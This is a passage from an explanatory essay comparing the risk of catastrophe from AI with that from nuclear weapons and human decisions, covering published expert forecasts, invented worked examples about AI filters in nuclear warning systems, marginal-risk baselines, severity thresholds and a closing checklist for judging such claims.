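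Experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert estimated a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. That share depends partly on how forecasters classified disasters. Some gave AI a high share because they thought it would play some part in almost any catastrophe, while others counted nuclear war and pandemics separately.

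People who run AI companies tend to give higher figures. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but he gave no deadline and didn't define the event, so nobody will be able to check the figure. In 2023 he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These executives know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also have reasons to portray their products as powerful.

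### The figures side by side

Rows with the same letter in the last column cover the same kind of event over the same period. A dash means the row has no counterpart. If a row has two estimates, they are in the same order as the groups or scenarios named in that row.

| Date | Period | Event | Who or what gave the estimate | Estimate | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | By 2100 | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | 8%; 4% | A |
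| 2022 | By 2100 | AI kills 10% of humanity | AI experts; superforecasters | 12%; 2.1% | A |
| 2026 | By 2100 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI experts, slow progress; rapid progress | 2%; 10% | A, loosely |
| 2022 | By 2100 | Nuclear weapons cause extinction | Experts; superforecasters | 0.55%; 0.074% | B |
| 2022 | By 2100 | AI causes extinction | Experts; superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% | B |
| 2022 | By 2030 | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | 1%; 0.5% | C, loosely |
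| 2026 | By 2030 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI experts, slow progress; rapid progress | 0.08%; 1% | C, loosely |
| 2024 | By 2045 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | 5%; 1% | – |
| 2026 | One year | Any nuclear use in war | Rule of succession | 1.2% | – |
| 2013 | One year | US or Russia launches on a false alarm | Fault tree (median) | 0.9% | – |
| 2023 | None given | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power | AI researchers | 5% | – |
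| 2024 | By 2100 | AI causes existential catastrophe | Worried group; skeptical group | 20%; 0.12% | – |
| 2025 | None given | Things go "really, really badly" | Dario Amodei | 25% | – |

In the A rows from 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. The experts leaned toward AI as the more likely cause, but different specialists assessed each danger, and they may be inclined to worry about their own subject. In the figures collected by Wash Park Prophet (2023), both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. The superforecasters' ranking of the two dangers therefore depended on how many deaths the question required.

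The C rows are closest to the near term, but they start from different years. At the nuclear experts' rate of about 0.11 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 is about 0.5 percent. That is six times the AI figure under slow progress but half the AI figure under rapid progress, so which danger looks greater by 2030 depends on how fast AI improves.

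These figures are too imprecise to show which risk is greater if the two are close. In 2022, superforecasters estimated a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, another group estimated a 1 percent chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The second estimate should have been much higher, even with five fewer years, because the event requires only about one-eightieth as many deaths.

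### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

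Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, were 20 points too low. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at only about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario. They later revised that figure to 75 percent.

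Forecasters who expect more capable AI to be more dangerous, as the 2026 panel does, would underestimate risk if they underestimated progress. For example, if a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 80 percent, the panel's figures imply a 0.26 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If the chance of rapid progress should have been 60 percent, the implied chance of catastrophe rises to 0.63 percent. The panel's view of how likely rapid progress is remains hard to determine. In late 2025 the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Critics pointed out that this is not a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed its wording.

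In a study of biological risk, the error affected a risk estimate more directly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. By their own reasoning, their estimate of the current risk was too low, at least without new safeguards.

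But better AI does not automatically produce bigger effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little change in employment and economic output so far. A catastrophe also depends on access, safeguards and how people respond, which a mathematics score does not measure. The forecasting record is a good reason to consider rapid progress more likely, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of its effects or to trust company leaders on danger because they were right about capability.

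Waiting will not reveal much about who is right. If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, a forecaster who put the risk at 1 percent will have done only slightly better than one who put it at 5 percent, since they gave that outcome a 99 and a 95 percent chance. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. AI systems may not help much either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody knows how far that skill extends to less conventional ones, such as what AI will do if progress is rapid.

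## How to set up the comparison

Even if everyone agreed on how likely each catastrophe is, a government would not know whether to keep AI out of its warning system, because the size of a risk doesn't show how much it would fall if one of its causes were removed. "Which is the greater risk?" combines four questions that matter for different decisions.

| Question | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Which causes more of today's total risk? | What to warn people about, and whom to hold responsible |
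| What would removing each one gain? | Whether to ban or restrict something |
| Which would do better at the same decision? | Whether to give a task to a person, a machine or both |
| Where does the next unit of effort buy the most safety? | How to spend a budget |

Someone can consistently answer "people" to one of these and "AI" to another.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a country with no AI in its warning system, a false alarm of nuclear attack reaches the leader 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Leaders launch in response to 1 percent of these alarms, so the annual risk of a mistaken launch is

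0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

The country then installs an AI system that recognizes and stops 80 percent of the false alarms, leaving 0.02 a year. If leaders still act on 1 percent of those, the risk falls to 0.02 percent a year. But they may find an alarm more believable once it has passed the filter. The AI lowers the risk only if leaders act on fewer than 5 percent of the remaining false alarms, because 0.02 × 0.05 is again 0.001. If they act on 8 percent, the risk rises to 0.16 percent a year.

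The general rule is

break-even share = old share / (1 − fraction of false alarms removed)

The number of alarms does not appear in it. That is convenient, since governments rarely publish that number.

The share of false alarms that leaders act on could rise from 1 to 5 percent without any carelessness. Suppose that one in five of the original false alarms was convincing, and that leaders acted on 5 percent of the convincing ones and none of the others. If the AI removes only the unconvincing alarms, leaders will act on 5 percent of what remains. Their behavior will not have changed, and they will act on as many false alarms as before. Leaders could also reasonably trust alarms more. If the AI lets every warning of a real attack through, the odds that an alarm is real rise fivefold, and a leader whose readiness to launch rose in proportion would cancel the whole benefit.

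The example leaves out missed attacks. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI might reduce those too. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, while American officials worry most about false alarms, so the two governments could judge the same filter differently. An AI could also raise false alarms of its own, and if it added 0.02 a year, the break-even share would fall to 2.5 percent.

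### When causes combine

At 8 percent, removing the AI would bring the risk back down from 0.16 to 0.1 percent, a cut of 37.5 percent. Removing human error, so that leaders never acted on a false alarm, would cut the risk by 100 percent. The two cuts add up to 137.5 percent because a mistaken launch needs both an alarm that gets through and a person who believes it, so preventing either one prevents the same war.

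Epidemiologists know that deaths attributed to different risks can't simply be added together. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives the example of five people who died after exposure to several health risks. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented three of the deaths, and so would removing smoking, but removing both would have prevented only four.

The usual way to make shares add up is to assign each death to a single cause. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of worldwide health statistics, does this by convention (Wang 2026, *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*). It counts the death of someone with both HIV and tuberculosis as an HIV death.

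Any convention for attributing nuclear risk to people or machines would be just as arbitrary. If we count whoever made the final decision as the cause, people account for all of the 0.16 percent, but if we count the first error instead, and every false alarm began in a sensor or a program, all of it is due to machines. A convention can help assign responsibility, but we can't use it to work out what a ban would achieve.

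"Removing" a cause also needs a definition. The 37.5 percent figure holds only if leaders would go back to acting on 1 percent of false alarms once the AI was gone. If they kept acting on 8 percent, and all the old alarms returned, the risk would rise to 0.8 percent. Human error also can't be eliminated. The Global Burden of Disease study handles this kind of problem by comparing current exposure with a stated minimum level, according to Vivarium's *Population Attributable Fractions*. A sensible minimum here might be the 1 percent of false alarms that leaders acted on before the AI arrived. Returning to that rate while keeping the filter would cut the risk by 87.5 percent.

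Two measures used by reactor engineers help explain why both sides of the argument can sound right. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) distinguishes a safety feature's "risk reduction worth", how much improving it could lower the risk, from its "risk achievement worth", how much risk it already prevents. In the invented example, a leader's judgment scores high on both. Perfect judgment would eliminate the risk, but launching on every alarm would raise it from 0.16 to 2 percent a year. Advocates of automation can therefore point out that human error is involved in every mistaken launch, while advocates of human control can point out that human judgment prevents 92 percent of the launches that false alarms could cause.

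Such measures depend on the model behind them. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned American regulators that gaps in the analysis of human performance distort the results, and that a group of parts can matter a great deal even if no single part does. Both problems apply to nuclear command. Nobody has good data on how leaders respond to alarms, and two attack sensors that back each other up may each look dispensable even though losing both would be serious.

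### Marginal risk needs a baseline

Researchers who study AI misuse usually estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates where possible, and then with them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to attacks such as phishing and ransomware. It compares attackers who gain nothing significant from AI with attackers who all use it fully. This is a reasonable way to study AI as a whole, but it reveals little about the effect of one more model.

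A more detailed comparison would add AI one step at a time. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes modeling the same process with no AI, with AI in some steps, and with AI in every feasible step. For nuclear warning, that could mean adding AI first to sensor analysis and then to the assessment given to the leader. A government might find that the first addition lowers the risk and the second raises it, which a single figure for "AI in nuclear command" would not show.

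Marginal risk is less helpful for loss of control, which has no baseline without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and total risk where it creates a new one. It also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. For the same reason, "AI doubles the risk" is uninformative without the original risk.

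The baseline can be a world before modern AI or one that already includes the riskiest models available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about stating which they use. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10 percent, each increase looks small, but together they bring the risk to 2.6 times its original level. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It finds that some companies' policies allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker protections. An armed force that compared each software upgrade only with the previous one could make the same mistake. A fixed baseline, such as the system as it stood in a particular year, avoids this problem.

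In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They suggest keeping the total chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mix of people and machines a country uses. They model this on nuclear power, where American regulators had by 1986 set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. To test a warning system, analysts would draw an event tree. It might start with an AI reporting a threat that doesn't exist, then branch according to whether another system corrects the error and whether an operator checks the original data.

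By that standard, the invented country was 10,000 times too dangerous even before it installed the AI. A great advantage of Saltini and Pan's approach is that nobody has to decide whether people or machines are to blame. But it is difficult to prove that a system meets the target. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree for false alarms is far too imprecise, and Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may be infeasible. They think it would still be worth attempting, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

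### Equal exposure

Comparing how well people and machines make the same decision is easiest where both make it often, as in driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain that a crash count depends on how far and where a system drives as well as how well it drives. A fair comparison uses rates per mile for the same kind of crash, on similar roads and in similar conditions.

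With those adjustments, Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the gap depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 7.1 million miles in which their rate was 80 percent below the human benchmark for crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent below it for crashes reported to the police. The choice of which human drivers to compare them with matters less. Over 25.3 million miles, their injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people in newer cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

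Nuclear decisions have no unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. No AI is known to have held launch authority, so the absence of AI-ordered launches is not evidence of good judgment. Comparing the number of incidents involving AI agents with the number of nuclear close calls would also be misleading, because agents carry out huge numbers of tasks. A rate per false alarm or per crisis would be better, provided the cases were equally hard. In the invented example, leaders seem to become eight times worse when the AI is introduced, but some or all of that change could be because the AI removed the easy cases.

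Real events will never provide enough cases for the comparison. Lin and colleagues note that even for cars, showing a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Simulations are the only substitute, and they should resemble real conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Researchers should also test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, because the combination can perform worse than the better of the two alone.

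### Where effort buys the most

The largest risk should not automatically get the most money. Wang criticizes the "fair-share principle", which would fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes. Road injuries cause a substantial share of ill health, but lower speed limits and seat-belt enforcement may reduce them more than medical research would. Similarly, a government that spent 37.5 percent of its nuclear safety budget on AI because AI accounted for 37.5 percent of the risk would be ignoring what the money could achieve.

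Suppose the invented country can spend $10 million to train its leaders so that they act on only 4 percent of the remaining false alarms, down from 8. For $40 million, it can improve the AI so that it removes 90 percent of false alarms, up from 80. Either measure would halve the risk, from 0.16 to 0.08 percent, so the government should buy the cheaper one, training, first. After that, improving the AI would cut the risk by only another 0.04 percentage points. Because the value of each measure depends on what else the government does, the government should compare whole plans.

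Experiments suggest that people find such choices hard. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, study threats to human survival, where any one catastrophe is enough to end humanity. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate chances. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, raising the first to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80, because

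0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent, while 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 percent

In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three such threats. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. In a later experiment, doing part of the arithmetic for participants did not help. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on the overall risk.

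For smaller risks the correction hardly matters. If the chances of surviving two threats are 95 and 99 percent, raising the first by one percentage point is worth only about 4 percent more than raising the second by the same amount, so a government can look for the largest absolute reduction in risk per dollar. The calculation also applies only to extinction, because after a war that killed ten million people, protecting the survivors from the next catastrophe would matter as much as it did before.

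### The period chosen

In a second invented example, human decisions carry a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year. The risk from AI starts at 0.05 percent and doubles every year. The running totals below are simple sums of the yearly risks, so they slightly overstate the true chance of a catastrophe.

| Year | Human risk | AI risk | Human total | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
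| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.55% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.15% |

The risk from AI is larger each year from year five, and its running total is larger from year six. Two analysts could agree on every number in the table even if one says that people are the greater danger over the next three years and the other says that AI is the greater danger over the next ten.

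The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5 percent from human decisions and 43 percent from AI. If the AI risk doubled every two years instead, it would not become the larger annual risk until year eight, and its running total would stay lower until year twelve. If safeguards stopped the growth after year four, the AI risk would always stay below the risk from human decisions.

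Nobody knows which of these curves is closest to reality, or whether the risk follows a smooth curve. *CENTRY* (2026) argues that the risk from an AI model can change with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use. An estimate therefore needs a date, and analysts should revise it as these factors change. The risk from human decisions probably changes over time too.

### Severity

The ranking of two risks can also reverse when the number of deaths is taken into account. Suppose one danger has a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a 0.01 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. The first is 100 times as likely, but the second has eight times the expected deaths, 800,000 compared with 100,000.

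The threshold for a catastrophe is a choice. Maas and colleagues note that an influential early definition left the threshold somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. Harms other than deaths may also count. RAND's (2024) assessment for the American government, which compared AI, nuclear war and four other hazards, also considered damage to ecosystems, societal stability and human capability.

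Extinction would also prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow, as Andrew Leigh points out in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026). People who give those lives full weight will care far more about extinction than they would if they counted only expected deaths, and a tiny probability that nobody can measure may then decide the whole comparison. Public opinion offers little help because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), small changes in wording can alter how much worse people judge extinction to be.

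A comparison is more informative if it keeps different levels of harm separate. In a survey by MIT FutureTech, experts considered 24 AI risks and, for each one, divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Analysts could similarly estimate the separate chances that nuclear war and AI would cause more than a million deaths, more than 100 million deaths, and extinction. Readers could then weigh each level by their own values.

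### Deep uncertainty

Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when they cannot agree on how an event would happen or how likely it is. Methods for quantifying risk cannot make up for missing evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed such methods for existential risk and found that none is best for every purpose, though they favor wider use of structured ways of collecting expert judgments.

Because the estimates are uncertain, the comparison should give each risk as a range and check whether the ranking holds across both ranges. If the annual human risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 percent, and the AI risk anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent, either could be larger. A government can still act without knowing which is. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm any warning would help against many human and machine errors, so it may be worth doing in either case. Officials can also work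 out the break-even point at which a measure becomes worthwhile, then judge whether the risk exceeds it. If that point is leaders acting on 5 percent of the false alarms that pass a filter, officials may be able to judge whether leaders would act on more than that, even with no idea of the annual risk of a mistaken launch.

### Deliberate harm

When a person uses AI to attack others, both the human decision and the AI contribute to the harm. Some classifications give such cases their own category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one that separates weaponization by criminals and by states from harms that turn out worse than developers expected. A separate category prevents double counting and keeps either side from claiming every attack as evidence for its view.

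The marginal calculation works as it does for accidents. If AI enabled ten times as many would-be mass killers to succeed, removing AI would cut the danger by 90 percent, and removing the intention to kill would cut it by 100 percent. But unlike faulty sensors, attackers adapt. If they can switch to another model that is just as useful, banning one may reduce the danger by much less than 90 percent.

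### A checklist

Anyone who meets a claim that AI is a greater risk than human decisions, or the reverse, can ask:

1. Which of the four questions does the claim answer, and does the decision at hand depend on that one?
2. How many deaths count as a catastrophe?
3. What period does the claim cover, and could either risk grow or shrink during it?
4. What is the baseline, and would people behave the same way if the AI were gone?
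5. Where do cases with both human and AI causes go, and has anyone counted them twice?
6. Did the people and the machines face equally many cases of equal difficulty?
7. Does the ranking hold across the whole plausible range of both estimates?
8. What would it cost to reduce each risk, and would one measure reduce both?
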